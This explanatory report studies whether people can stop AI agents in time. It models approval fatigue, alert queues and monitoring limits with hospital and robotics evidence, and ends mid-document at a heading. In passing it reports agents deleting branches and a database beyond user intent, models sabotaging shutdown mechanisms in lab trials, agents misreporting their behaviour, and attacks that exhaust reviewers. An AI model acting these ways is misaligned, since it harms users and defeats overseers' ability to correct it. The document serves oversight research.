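# Whether people stop autonomous agents in time: evidence from hospital alarms, on-call work and AI agents

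## What must happen before a stop comes in time

AI agents are programs in which a language model uses tools to run commands on a computer, edit files, send messages and place orders, sometimes taking many steps between human instructions. The companies that sell and use agents count on people to supervise this work and stop it when it goes wrong. Whether people can do so depends partly on timing. *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, an engineering article about Anthropic's coding agent, gives a case adapted from the company's internal incident log. A user asked the agent to "clean up old branches", branches being parallel versions of a program under development. The agent listed the branches on the shared server, picked out those whose names fitted a pattern, and issued a command to delete them. The user may have meant only the copies on their own machine. A person at the keyboard could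 have stopped the agent between the listing and the deletion.

### From trouble to halt

The trouble first has to become detectable. Then either an alert (any signal meant to make a person look or act) has to fire, or a person has to be watching already. That person has to notice, judge that something is wrong, and act. Finally, the system has to halt. If any one step fails, the harm can happen, and the steps fail for different reasons.

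Some trouble gives no early sign because the steps leading to it, such as listing branches or matching names, are ordinary work. *The Law of Stop*, by the legal scholar Oren Perez (2026), describes an assistant that drifts beyond its task one reasonable step at a time, so that no single step would justify a stop. Software can still detect such drift. Perez cites an experiment by Dhodapkar and Pishori in which a monitor caught about 95% of violations, on average 3.7 steps before they happened. For a fast agent, though, 3.7 steps may take only seconds.

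Even a detectable error may raise no alert. Anthropic tested an automated check, software that allows or blocks an agent's action without asking a person, on 52 real actions in which Claude Code had gone further than its user wanted. Anthropic reports that the check let nine of them (17%) through, so no one would have been alerted. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the check had identified the danger but wrongly classed the action as one the user had agreed to. With only 52 cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%, and Anthropic has since strengthened the check. Blocking an action may not alert anyone either. The agent receives the refusal and tries another approach, and the software prompts the user only after three refusals in a row or twenty in a session.

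The person overseeing the agent must then notice that something is wrong. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) points out that this person is usually also the agent's user, with their own job to finish, and that agents produce intermediate steps faster than anyone can meaningfully review them. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that the median Claude Code turn, from when the agent starts working until it stops, lasted around 45 seconds, so someone who looks away for a minute will often come back to finished work.

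A person who notices something odd still has to decide what it means. According to Mitchell and colleagues, even working out why an agent chose a particular tool can be impossible in practice, and experienced developers fall back on shortcuts such as treating the agent's stated plan as a reliable guide to what it will do. Agents can also give misleading accounts of their own behaviour. Lisanne Bainbridge warned in 1983 that the more a machine does by itself, the less practice its operator gets, and the less ready the operator is on the rare occasion when they have to step in. Mitchell and colleagues argue that this now applies to agents, though theirs is a position paper and much of its support comes from other kinds of automation.

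People who correctly judge that something should be stopped do not always stop it. Airline pilots must abandon a landing and go around if the approach is unstable, and they have the training and authority to do so. But Perez cites a Flight Safety Foundation project which found that pilots go around in only about 3% of unstable approaches. Most landings from unstable approaches presumably turn out fine, which may be part of why pilots continue. In other cases, the person present has no means to act. Perez imagines an agent that lets a connected oven overheat while the only person at home is a child without an account.

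The stop itself can then fail. An agent's work may be spread over several programs and services, so stopping it in one place can leave it running in another. Tasks it has already scheduled and instructions it has already sent can remain active. An abrupt stop can do damage, as in a chemical plant, where operators have to shut the process down in a set order. Perez also cites laboratory trials in which some models sabotaged a shutdown mechanism to finish a task. In more realistic scenarios, resistance to shutdown was among the rarer faults.

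### The two clocks

Whether a stop comes in time depends on a comparison between two durations. *Time to harm* runs from the first detectable sign of trouble to damage that nobody can undo. *Response latency* runs from the start of an alert to the person's first relevant action. Latency is only one part of the delay on the human side. Some time passes between the first sign and the alert, and more passes between the person's first action, which may be no more than opening a window to look, and the moment the system is at rest. Write *d* for the delay before the alert, *r* for response latency, *s* for the time from first action to halt, and *T* for time to harm. The stop is in time if

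*d* + *r* + *s* < *T*

Suppose the alert fires 5 seconds after the first sign of trouble, the person turns to it 40 seconds later, and reading the screen and pressing stop take another 10 seconds. The stop then comes 55 seconds after the first sign, which is soon enough if the harm takes two minutes to become permanent, but too late to prevent a deletion like the one reported in Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds*.

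When there is no alert, *d* and *r* merge into a single period, the time a watching person takes to see the sign and respond. A *missed intervention* is a case that needed a stop or a refusal and either got none or got one only after the harm was done, even if the person responded quickly.

Most late stops are probably recoverable. Anthropic estimated that 0.8% of the actions agents took through its public interface appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. That share is small, but it matters for an agent that makes thousands of calls. The estimate also comes from a language model that classified each action separately, so it may miss series of edits that are individually reversible but very hard to undo together.

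### Interrupts and approval prompts

People supervise agents in two main ways, and the clock matters very differently in each.

An *interrupt* is a person's act of stopping an agent that is already working. The agent does not wait for the person, so if the person is slow, the work and the harm continue, and the inequality above applies in full.

An *approval prompt* is a request that holds an action until a person allows or refuses it. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes the steps required: the agent pauses before a consequential action, presents structured information to a human decision-maker, and resumes only on an explicit, recorded decision. If the request to delete the branches comes up while the developer is at lunch, the branches are still there after lunch, and the late answer has only delayed the work.

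Once an agent has asked for permission, the risk is that the person will approve a harmful action without reading the request. People who get too many requests can stop reading them, which is usually called *approval fatigue*. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) illustrates this with two hypothetical safeguards. Guard A asks its reviewer about five actions, and the reviewer reads each one. Guard B asks about hundreds, and by the three-hundredth harmless request the reviewer is clicking by habit, so a malicious action late in the queue gets through even though Guard B involves more human oversight. The example shows how limited attention could run out, but measuring the size of the effect takes experiments. Users approve 97% of permission prompts in Claude Code, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), but that figure doesn't settle the question because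 most of those requests are probably safe, and a careful reviewer would approve most of them too.

Attackers may exploit the same weakness. The *2026 Singapore Consensus* cites Google DeepMind's work on possible attacks meant to tire reviewers out or show them harmless-looking summaries of harmful actions. It also reports Microsoft's view that only higher-impact or uncertain actions should go to a human reviewer.

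The two arrangements therefore need different measurements. For interrupts, the useful measure is how long people take compared with how long they have. For approval prompts, it is the share of harmful requests that people refuse, and a very fast answer may be a bad sign.

Products can also switch from one arrangement to the other. Claude Code used to ask before running commands or modifying files unless the user changed the settings. Since August 14, 2026, new sessions on Anthropic's Pro, Max and Team plans have by default sent such actions to an automated check, with manual approval as a fallback if the check keeps blocking actions. For much of the work, the person can now only interrupt. Anthropic had argued earlier that year that good oversight means being in a position to intervene when it matters, and does not require a person to approve every action. That is reasonable, but being in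 that position helps only when *T* is longer than the time the person needs.

### The legal requirement for a stop button

*Article 14* of the EU AI Act requires providers to deliver high-risk systems in such a way that the people overseeing them can "interrupt the system through a 'stop' button or a similar procedure" that brings the system to a halt in a safe state. "High-risk" is a legal category that covers uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as biometric identification, and AI in certain products that fall under the EU safety laws listed in Annex I. A coding agent doing routine software work would normally fall outside both groups.

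The requirement does not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the amending law called the Digital Omnibus on AI, starts it on December 2, 2027 for Annex III systems and August 2, 2028 for Annex I systems. Systems already on the market by the relevant date are covered only if their design later changes significantly. The exception is systems intended for public authorities, which must comply by August 2, 2030.

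Article 14 sets no response time. Its first paragraph requires that people can "effectively" oversee the system, and a court might one day interpret that word to include speed. But as Perez notes, the Act does not specify who may order a halt or on what evidence. A working stop button also doesn't ensure that someone will press it in time, and Perez gives an example. In February 2026 a man fell at the foot of an escalator in a station near Boston and his clothing caught in the steps. Riders passed him for more than twenty minutes and nobody pressed the marked stop button beside them. He died ten days later. The transit authority then ran a campaign reminding riders to use the buttons, and when the same escalator trapped a second person that July, someone stopped it within about two minutes. Two accidents are weak evidence that the campaign worked, since the man's death had also been in the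 news and the circumstances differed.

Perez also had two language models code about 1,400 entries from a public database of AI incidents. No stop occurred in roughly 80% of the 1,213 entries he kept. The database includes deepfakes, fraud and biased risk scores, and where a stop was possible but didn't happen, people often lacked the legal authority or technical capacity to make one, so the 80% is not a rate of human inattention.

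### Why hospitals and on-call teams

Direct measurements of people supervising AI agents began only in 2025, but hospitals and software companies have studied a similar problem for much longer. A bedside monitor sounds an alarm when a patient's heart rate or oxygen level crosses a limit, and researchers can compare the time of the alarm with the time a nurse responds. On-call engineers take turns being available day and night to repair failing software, and the paging system records when it sent an alert and when the engineer confirmed receiving it. In both jobs, one person looks after several patients or services at once, and many alerts turn out to need no action.

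An *actionable alert* correctly reports a condition that needs human action. An accurate alarm may not be actionable, for example when a reading crosses the limit but returns to normal by itself. *Alarm fatigue* is harder to define. Michels, Gilbert and colleagues (2025), in *Alarm fatigue in healthcare*, reviewed 32 publications and found that many gave no proper definition. Their own working definition combines sensory overload, emotional strain and reduced responsiveness after repeated exposure to frequent or non-actionable alarms. Most of the research they found used questionnaires, and they cite only four studies that measured response time. Nurses' reports of feeling worn out point to a real problem, but they do not show how late anyone arrived. A narrower, behavioural definition is more useful for questions of timing: slower or absent response to alerts after exposure to many that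 needed no action.

Hospital alarms and on-call work are imperfect comparisons for stopping agents. Hospital response times include the time a nurse takes to walk to a room, which someone at a keyboard doesn't need. But hospital figures are not necessarily too pessimistic, because an agent can finish its damage in seconds, while a patient whose heart has stopped usually has a few minutes. On-call engineers are the closer match, since they also work through a screen and often face a fault that is spreading through software. However, they are generally repairing something that has broken, whereas a person overseeing an agent may have to work out whether a program that seems to be working well is doing the wrong thing.

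The largest gap comes before the alert. A hospital monitor measures oxygen against a fixed limit, and a falling level normally sets off the alarm. An agent that deletes the wrong branches uses a valid command that runs without an error message, so there may be nothing to trigger an alert. Response times from wards and paging systems are measured from the alert, so they are evidence about *r* but don't cover mistakes that trigger no alert.

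## How delay grows with the number of agents: a calculation

A stop comes in time only if every step before it works, so its chance is a product:

P(timely stop) = P(alert fires) × P(person notices it) × P(person judges it correctly) × P(*r* + *s* < *T*)

As before, *r* is response latency, *s* is the time from the person's first action to the halt, and *T* is time to harm. The formula sets *d*, the delay before the alert, to zero. A late alert leaves less time to stop the harm. With a 90% chance of success at each of the four steps, the person stops the harm in time in about 66% of cases. Some steps may have far worse odds. *ParallelPilot* (Long, Shi and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment in which 94% of developers failed to detect sabotage by their coding agent.

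Multiplying the chances is correct if each one covers only the cases that got through the earlier steps. In practice the figures come from separate studies, and multiplying those assumes that the steps are independent, meaning that success at one step doesn't change the chance of success at the next. That assumption is doubtful. An obvious deletion is easy both to detect and to judge, which makes the true chance higher than the product. Haste makes it lower. Suppose half of all people judge an alert correctly and half respond fast enough. Independence gives a 25% chance of a correct stop in time, but if the fast half are exactly the people who didn't read the alert properly, nobody makes one.

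### Why most alerts are false

When harmful actions are rare, even a good detector raises mostly false alerts. Suppose that one action in 1,000 is harmful, and that a detector flags 95% of harmful actions and 1% of harmless ones. Out of 100,000 actions, 100 are harmful, and the detector flags 95 of them. It also flags 999 of the 99,900 harmless actions. The person gets 1,094 alerts, of which 95 are actionable. Bayes' rule gives the same answer directly:

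P(harmful, given an alert) = (0.95 × 0.001) / (0.95 × 0.001 + 0.01 × 0.999) ≈ 8.7%

Someone who dismissed all these alerts without reading them would be right 91% of the time, which would encourage the habit.

Flagging all 100 harmful actions would raise the actionable share only to 9.1%, whereas cutting the false flags from 1% to 0.1% of harmless actions would raise it to 49%. The share also falls as agents become safer, unless the detector improves too. If an agent takes a harmful action only once in 10,000 actions, under 1% of the same detector's alerts are actionable.

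### One person's queue

False alerts still take time to judge. Suppose each agent raises four alerts an hour. With the detector above, this means the agent takes an action about every ten seconds and raises an actionable alert roughly every three hours. Suppose also that one person judges all the alerts in order of arrival, taking 1.5 minutes on average for each.

Queueing theorists call the simplest version of this an M/M/1 queue. The first M stands for "memoryless" and means that alerts arrive at random at a steady average rate, so a recent alert doesn't change the chance of another. The second M means that the time taken to judge an alert is random in a similar way, with many short times and a few long ones. The 1 means that a single person judges the alerts.

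With *N* agents, alerts create 6*N* minutes of work an hour, so the person is busy for a share ρ = *N*/10 of the time. An alert waits an average of ρ/(1 − ρ) × 1.5 minutes before the person turns to it. The chance that an alert is still unresolved after *t* minutes, counting both the wait and the time spent judging it, is exp(−(1 − ρ) × *t*/1.5). Pressing stop takes no time in this example.

| Agents | Share of time busy | Mean wait | Unresolved after 5 minutes | Resolved within 9 seconds |
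|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10 seconds | 5% | 9% |
| 5 | 50% | 1.5 minutes | 19% | 5% |
| 8 | 80% | 6 minutes | 51% | 2% |
| 9 | 90% | 13.5 minutes | 72% | 1% |
| 10 | 100% | grows without limit | – | – |

Going from eight agents to nine adds an eighth to the work but more than doubles the wait. A person who is busy half the time can catch up after a run of alerts, but one who is busy 90% of the time has little spare time to do so, and with ten agents there is no spare time at all. With twelve agents, eight more alerts arrive each hour than the person can judge, so about 64 are still waiting at the end of an eight-hour shift.

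The last column is for harm as fast as the nine-second database deletion. A person with one agent stops it in time in about 9% of cases, even if they notice every alert and judge it correctly. That figure would be zero if every judgement took exactly 1.5 minutes, but in the model many are very short.

The wait also depends on how much judging times vary. *Queue & AI* (2026), which models human review of AI output as a queue for one scarce reviewing team, multiplies the wait by (1 + *c*²)/2, where *c* is the standard deviation of the service time divided by its mean. In the M/M/1 queue *c* is 1, so the factor is also 1. If every alert took equally long, the waits would halve. If most needed a glance and a few needed a long investigation, so that *c* was 2, the wait with eight agents would be 15 minutes instead of six. All these averages describe a queue that has settled, which can take longer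 than a working day near full load. If someone starts the morning with nothing pending, then for the first few hours alerts will wait less than the table shows.

The table covers agents that keep working unless a person interrupts them. An agent held at an approval prompt does nothing while it waits, so it raises no further alerts. If ten agents each work for 15 minutes on average and then stop to ask, the queue can never hold more than ten requests, and the mean wait is about 2.6 minutes instead of growing without limit. However, each agent is idle for about a fifth of the time. Companies that switch off approval prompts avoid this idle time, but their agents then keep working while alerts wait for a person, which uses up some of the time to harm.

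### Fan-out

Robotics researchers worked on a similar problem two decades ago, when they wanted one person to run several robots. In 2003 Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, defined *neglect time* as how long a robot can go without attention before its performance drops below an acceptable level. *Interaction time* is how long the person needs to get it going again. *Fan-out*, the number of robots one person can operate at once, is then

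fan-out = neglect time / interaction time + 1

An agent that needs 1.5 minutes of attention in every 15 has a neglect time of 13.5 minutes, so its fan-out is 13.5/1.5 + 1 = 10. The queue above also breaks down at 10 agents. A person supervising that many has no free time left, so fan-out is a maximum and a poor target.

Olsen and Goodrich saw other problems with it. Slowing a robot down increases its neglect time, often without getting any more done, and each interaction takes more effort as the number of robots grows. A year later Olsen and Wood, in *Fan-out*, reported that neglect times measured in advance were too long, because people saw robots heading for dead ends and redirected them early. They used the time a robot stays active instead. *FleetScape* (2026) applied that version to choose the size of a drone fleet, with each drone needing attention about every 263 seconds. *From Warfighting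 Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023) points out that giving one command to many robots can also raise fan-out. That could help with stopping a whole group of agents, but not with alerts that each need a separate judgement.

The formula has no term for a robot that needs help while the person is busy elsewhere. Mitchell, Cummings and Sheridan (2005), in *Mitigation of Human Supervisory Control Wait Times through Automation Strategies*, added one:

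fan-out = neglect time / (interaction time + waiting time) + 1

Waiting time includes time in the queue and time before the person notices that anything is wrong. In the example above, waits grow with the number of agents the person already has, so the ceiling depends on that number. The formula gives a ceiling of 5.5 agents for a person who has five, but only 2.8 for a person who has eight. The ceiling matches the number of agents the person has at about 5.3, roughly half the original ceiling.

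Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, measured such waits. Twelve people each supervised four simulated military drones in two 30-minute sessions. Some had only a text table of the schedule, while others had software that armed and fired by itself unless they vetoed it within 30 seconds. Drones waited 35 seconds on average when they had to queue, and 264 seconds when the operator hadn't noticed their problem. Including the waits cut the predicted number of drones one person could supervise by 36% to 67%, with the smallest cut for the most automated version. Only three people used each version, so comparisons between versions are shaky. The experimenters also treated inactivity as a failure to notice a problem, so they may have counted silent thinking too. Still, the gap between 35 and 264 seconds suggests that a queue model,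 which assumes the person notices every alert immediately, leaves out most of the delay.

The corrected formula can also set the limit on team size too low. In *Developing Performance Metrics for the Supervisory Control of Multiple Robots* (Crandall and Cummings, 2007), twelve people used two, four, six or eight simulated robots to collect objects from a maze. Mean waits rose from 9 seconds with two robots to 27 with four, 45 with six and 68 with eight. People performed best with four to six robots. With eight they collected no more than with six, and they left more robots behind when time ran out. Using the measured times, the original formula gives a limit of between two and about four robots, depending on the team size, and the corrected one always gives fewer than two. A robot waiting in a maze mostly loses time, so people could let some of them wait without doing much harm. The waits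 also grew steadily, without a sudden surge, as one would expect when a waiting robot makes no further requests.

### What the averages leave out

Alerts often come in bursts, because agents share servers, accounts and models. If an outage triggers alerts from five agents at once, the person reaches the last alert after about six minutes, four times the average wait in the table. Such waits can occur even when the average load is low. *Reverse to Advance* (2026), a paper on robot learning, estimates from single-robot tests that ten robots would keep one operator busy 8.5% to 31% of the time, depending on the task. It adds that these averages do not limit how many alerts can arrive at once or how long the waits can be.

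Switching between agents also takes time. Crandall and Cummings put it at about 1.7 seconds in their maze, but remembering what a half-finished coding task was for surely takes longer. Cummings and Mitchell could not separate switching time from the rest of the interaction. If switching adds 30 seconds to each alert in the queue example, the mean wait with five agents rises from 1.5 minutes to four, and the queue starts to grow without limit at seven and a half agents instead of ten.

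The calculation also assumes that the person is equally alert at every load. Cummings and Mitchell note that people lose track of a situation when they are overloaded, and also when they have too little to do and become bored or complacent. A person with one quiet agent may be reading something else when the alert comes, so the top row of the table is probably too optimistic. Cummings and Mitchell also cite studies in which performance fell markedly once operators were busy more than 70% of the time, which in the example means more than seven agents.

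People also ignore some alerts. Suppose someone with nine agents ignores a third of all alerts at random. They are now busy 60% of the time, and the mean wait for the alerts they do answer falls from 13.5 minutes to 2.25. In a log, response times would look much better, even though a third of the harmful actions got no response. Some of the improvement is real, because if an action takes five minutes to cause harm, the person now resolves 49% of all alerts in time, up from 28%. It was a mistake to give one person nine agents, but once they are this overloaded, skipping some alerts is sensible.

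### Changing the order and number of alerts

Reviewing alerts in a better order shortens the wait for urgent ones a great deal when the backlog is long. Suppose software marks a tenth of the alerts as urgent and the person always takes those next. With nine agents, urgent alerts then wait 1.5 minutes on average instead of 13.5, and the others wait 14.8. If the person also drops whatever they are judging when an urgent alert arrives, the urgent wait falls to about nine seconds, and they resolve 95% of urgent alerts within five minutes. These gains depend on the software ranking alerts correctly. If it marks a harmful action as routine, that alert waits longer than it would have with no ranking.

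Removing false alerts shortens the wait for all the others. If each agent raises two alerts an hour instead of four, and all the removed alerts were false, the mean wait with nine agents falls to 1.2 minutes and the share unresolved after five minutes falls from 72% to 16%.

Usually, though, a stricter detector also misses more real trouble. Suppose that halving the alerts lowers the share of harmful actions the detector catches from 95% to 80%. Suppose also that the harm takes five minutes and that the person notices every alert and judges it correctly. The stricter setting then raises the chance of a timely stop from 27% to 67% with nine agents, but lowers it from 90% to 77% with one. The right setting therefore depends on how many agents one person oversees, and a threshold tuned on a single agent may be badly wrong for a group.

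Sharing the work between people helps too. *Operating Imperfect AI* (2026) models a pool of human experts who take escalated tasks from a common queue. In the example above, the mean wait is six minutes when two people supervise eight agents each, but it drops to 2.7 minutes if they answer alerts from all sixteen agents together. Each person then has to understand sixteen tasks, so switching between them uses up some of the time saved.

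None of these changes does much to prevent harm that takes nine seconds. Even with no other alerts pending, a person finishes judging within nine seconds only about 10% of the time, so better ordering and quieter detectors cannot raise the figure above that. Faster judgement can help, as can making the action take longer to become permanent or holding it until someone answers. *SARC* (2026), a proposed framework for governing agents, requires designers to state how long each escalated action stays reversible. If the people reviewing the queue cannot answer within that time, the system refuses the action by default. *SARC* calls escalation without such a limit "deferred autonomy".

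### How many agents one person can supervise

*Span of control* is management researchers' term for the number of workers one manager can supervise effectively. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) apply the idea to AI agents in *Intelligent AI Delegation*, a Google DeepMind paper. They consider it crucial to know how many agents one expert can watch before tiredness or mistakes become a problem, but give no number. They expect the answer to depend on the task, the consequences of mistakes and the reliability of the agents.

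Others also leave the number open. Foster (2026), in *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science*, says that detailed supervision may be feasible with one agent and is not with hundreds, which leaves the numbers in between undecided. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) also treats the right threshold for oversight as unestablished, especially when one operator runs many agents at once. Richard, Frase and colleagues (2026), in *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control*, reviewed 240 testing practices but did not assess the supervision of agents, partly because assessing it requires experiments with people. They list how to measure a manageable supervisory load as an important question.

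In practice, people choose how many agents to run. Long and colleagues interviewed 14 experienced developers in a Microsoft research group, eight of whom usually ran three coding sessions at once. Most had never run more than eight. According to *The Shift to Agentic AI* (2026), nearly 29% of OpenAI's internal users of the coding agent Codex managed five or more agents at once at some point in the period studied, while about two thirds of outside users never ran two at once. These figures show how many agents people find productive, which may be more than they can stop in time. When Long and colleagues gave 16 developers tools for planning and tracking parallel sessions, the developers ran about one more agent at peak, but their sense of control did not improve significantly.

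Some proposals would limit reviewers' workload anyway. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) suggests a fixed cap on total review time, such as 100 hours a week across all of an institution's examiners. The cap keeps reviewers from having to rush, but it doesn't by itself shorten a backlog. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, recommends a maximum load per reviewer. An organisation that exceeded it would have to slow its agents down, pause the less important ones or add reviewers.

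Reid and colleagues let each organisation set its own maximum, but they describe a test that could help. The organisation plants known errors among the real requests and compares how many reviewers catch at their normal load with how many they catch when they have enough time. Repeating the test with three, five and eight agents per person would show where the catch rate starts to fall.

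## Laboratory experiments on false alarms and workload

The queueing example assumes that a worker notices every alert and spends the same average time on each, whether one in two is real or one in a hundred. Psychologists have tested such assumptions since the 1940s and found that people do not work this way. The experiments are artificial, but unlike studies of hospital and software company records, they let the experimenter choose how many alarms are false, or how many patients one person watches, and hold the rest of the job constant. If responses then change, the cause is fairly clear.

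### How people treat alarms that are often false

Getty, Swets and colleagues (1995), in *System Operator Response to Warnings of Danger*, gave people a tracking task, which typically means keeping a pointer on a moving target, and interrupted it with warnings. They varied the warnings' *positive predictive value*, the share of warnings that are true, which was 8.7% for the detector in the earlier example. Bonuses and penalties rewarded both accurate tracking and quick answers to the warnings, so people had to choose between the two each time a warning appeared.

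People answered quickly when most warnings were true, but mostly late when few were. When the share of true warnings was middle to low, response times fell into two clusters, one short and one long.

An average doesn't show a split like that. Suppose half of all responses take 5 seconds and half take 60. If the harm takes 30 seconds, half of the responses come well in time, even though the mean response time of 32.5 seconds is too late.

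People's strategies were also close to the best possible under the experiment's bonuses and penalties. In a simplified example, a person might lose 1 point for leaving the main task and 10 points for answering a true warning slowly. Answering at once then gives a better average score only if more than one warning in ten is true, so with a predictive value of 8.7% it is better to carry on with the main task. If the penalty for a slow answer is 100 points, the threshold falls to 1%, and the person should answer every warning at once.

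On this account, a slow response may be a reasonable reaction to the chance that an alarm is real. Telling people to pay more attention doesn't change that chance, or what is lost by responding to a false alarm or missing a real one. These losses can also fall on different people. A developer loses time on every false alert, but if an agent deletes a customer database, much of the loss falls on others, so a response that makes sense for the developer could be far too slow for the company. Getty and colleagues called their experiment preliminary, and their participants had only points or money at stake, so nurses or engineers may start to delay at a quite different predictive value.

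*Human Probability Matching Behaviour In Response To Alarms Of Varying Reliability* (Bliss, Gilson and Deaton, 1995) examined whether people respond to alarms at all. In the experiment, 138 undergraduates did a demanding task that needed quick hand movements while alarms sounded, of which 25%, 50% or 75% were true. The alarms had three levels of urgency, each with its own colour and cockpit sound. About 90% of the students matched their response rate to the share of alarms that were true, so they answered roughly a quarter of them when 25% were true. The other 10% or so answered all of the alarms or none.

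Psychologists call this *probability matching*, and it is usually a poor strategy. If 25 of 100 alarms are true and a person answers 25 at random, they catch about six true alarms, miss about 19 and waste about 19 responses. Answering every alarm would catch all 25 true ones, and answering none would save the effort of responding. People who can tell which alarms look serious will do better than random. But if matching continued down to a predictive value of 8.7%, well below anything that Bliss and colleagues tested, people would ignore more than nine in ten alerts. Without a way to tell them apart, they would ignore true and false alerts at the same rate.

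The two experiments differ in how rational people appeared. Getty's participants had explicit bonuses and penalties and could answer late instead of not at all, which may explain the difference. In both experiments, more false alarms led to fewer or later responses.

### Getting used to a warning

People can also stop responding to warnings because they have seen them many times. This is *habituation*, a declining response to a repeated stimulus, and it can happen even if the warnings are accurate. In 2018 Vance, Jenkins and colleagues reported two experiments on habituation to computer warnings. In the first, people looked at security warnings in a brain scanner over a five-day working week while the researchers tracked their eye movements. Attention to the warnings fell over the week and recovered only partly between days. It fell much less when the researchers kept changing the warnings'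 appearance.

The second experiment lasted three weeks and took place outside the laboratory. People installed apps on their own mobile devices and received warnings about the permissions the apps requested. They heeded the warnings less as the weeks went by, but the drop was much smaller for people whose warnings varied in appearance.

Habituation and doubts about an alarm's accuracy need different remedies. A new colour or layout may get someone to look at an approval prompt again. But if the last 99 prompts were harmless, they still have good reason to expect the next one to be harmless, and may approve it without working out what the command does. Three weeks is also short compared with the time people spend in a job, and they may eventually get used to the variety.

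### Acting on an alarm and relying on silence

*Compliance* means acting when an alarm sounds. *Reliance* means assuming all is well when no alarm sounds and getting on with something else. People can do one without the other. For example, a developer might ignore most of an agent's notifications but still assume the agent is fine when there are none.

*Integrating Imperfect Automated Aids into Multi-Task Situations* (Colcombe, 2006), a dissertation on cockpit alerts, explains how an alarm's sensitivity affects pilots. A sensitive alarm misses little, so pilots feel free to attend to other tasks while it is quiet. But it also gives many false alarms, so they respond more slowly when it sounds. Pilots take a less sensitive alarm more seriously, but they have to keep checking for threats it has missed, and their other tasks suffer.

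Dixon, Wickens and McCarley tested in 2007 whether compliance and reliance are separate. Thirty-two students did a tracking task while monitoring a system for faults with an automated aid. The aid tended to miss faults for some students and to give false alarms for others. Misses seemed to affect only reliance, while false alarms affected both and harmed overall performance more. So the two are partly separate, but people whose aid often raises false alarms may come to distrust its silence as well.

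Not every experiment has found false alarms to be worse than misses. *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting* (Wickens and Colcombe, 2007) tested alerts about nearby aircraft that gave four false alarms for every miss. The alerts improved people's accuracy and their performance on a second task, and Wickens and Colcombe concluded that a raised false-alarm rate can be justified because the consequences of a miss are so serious. Yet in Colcombe's dissertation, which used the same kind of display, higher false-alarm rates worsened tracking and memory. These findings can both be true if an alert with many false alarms is better than one that misses threats but worse than one with few errors of either kind. The harm from false alarms probably also depends a lot on how quickly a person can check an alert. A pilot with a traffic display may need only a glance, while someone checking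 an agent's command may have to read several files.

Colcombe also tried alerts that showed how likely a threat was, but they did not reduce the harm from the extra false alarms. Sounds quickly drew people's attention to the possible collision, but took it away from whatever they were doing.

People can also pay too much attention to a bad warning. In Meyer's *Effects of warning validity and proximity on responses to warnings* (2001), participants partly adjusted to how valid the warnings were, but kept responding to invalid ones until the end of the experiment. They found invalid warnings especially hard to ignore when these were part of the display they were judging. A risk label in an approval prompt might therefore influence people even if it were often wrong.

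Over-reliance may well be the greater danger with agents. When Anthropic's automated check let an overreaching action through, a user who took silence to mean the action was safe would have had no reason to look. Colcombe notes that over-reliance does the most damage the first time an alarm system misses something, because until then the person has had no reason to doubt it.

### Watching without an alarm

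Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh measured this kind of over-reliance, usually called *complacency*, in 1993. In four half-hour sessions on a simple flight simulator, participants steered and managed the fuel by hand while an automated routine monitored the engine and dealt with faults. The routine missed some faults, which the participants were supposed to catch. Its reliability stayed at either 56% or 88% throughout for some participants and switched between the two every ten minutes for others.

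People whose automated routine stayed equally reliable throughout caught only about a third of the faults it missed, while those whose routine kept changing in reliability caught about four fifths. In a second experiment, people only had to monitor the engine, and they detected the faults the routine missed very well at every level of reliability. The faults were therefore easy enough to see, and people in the first experiment missed them because they had other work to do. Someone who writes a report while an agent edits code is in much the same position, particularly if the agent has been performing steadily.

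People also get worse at watching over time, even when they have no other task. During the Second World War, Norman Mackworth studied this for the Royal Air Force, whose radar operators were missing signals towards the end of long watches. He had people watch a pointer that moved around a blank dial in small steps, one per second. Twelve times every half-hour, at irregular intervals, it jumped twice the usual distance, and they had to press a key when they saw this. In his 1948 results, people missed about 16% of the jumps in the first half-hour and 26% in the second. After that they got only slightly worse, missing 28% in the fourth.

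Most of this *vigilance decrement* came within the first hour, and researchers have since reported a decline over coding sessions too. *Hospital Technicians & Information Overload* (Haight, Wetz and colleagues, 2018) suggests that hospital technicians who watch monitors should hand over to someone else every two to four hours. If their work resembles Mackworth's task, handing over that often would help with tiredness later in a shift but come too late to prevent most of the early decline.

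Real monitoring work may not follow the same curve. *Virtual Monitoring Technician Performance in High-Fidelity Simulations of Remote Patient Monitoring* (Sanghavi, Peng and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 technicians who watched the heart traces of 36 simulated patients for an hour. Their performance did not change significantly, though with only 12 people the experiment could easily have missed a moderate decline. Performance was low throughout, with 52% of responses correct. The technicians scored 0.477 on sensitivity, which measures how well people tell signals from everything else and is zero for someone who is guessing. If half of all cases were signals, a person with that score who favored neither answer would be right about 59% of the time.

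The type of alert affected recognition time far more than how much of the hour had passed. Technicians recognised urgent alerts, which combined sound with a visual signal, in 9 seconds, and the two less urgent kinds with sound in 35 and 39 seconds. Advisory alerts, which were only visual, took 13 minutes. The advisory alerts were also the least important, so the difference can't all be attributed to sound. But an agent's status light has the same weakness when nobody is looking at it, and many agents can finish a task in less than 13 minutes.

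People also miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. In a 2005 experiment by Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, people searched cluttered pictures for a tool, much as airport staff search luggage for weapons. They missed 7% of the tools when half of the pictures contained one, but 30% when one picture in a hundred did. Seriously harmful actions by agents are probably much rarer than one in a hundred, and few laboratory experiments last long enough to study events that a person may see once a year.

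### One person watching up to 48 patients

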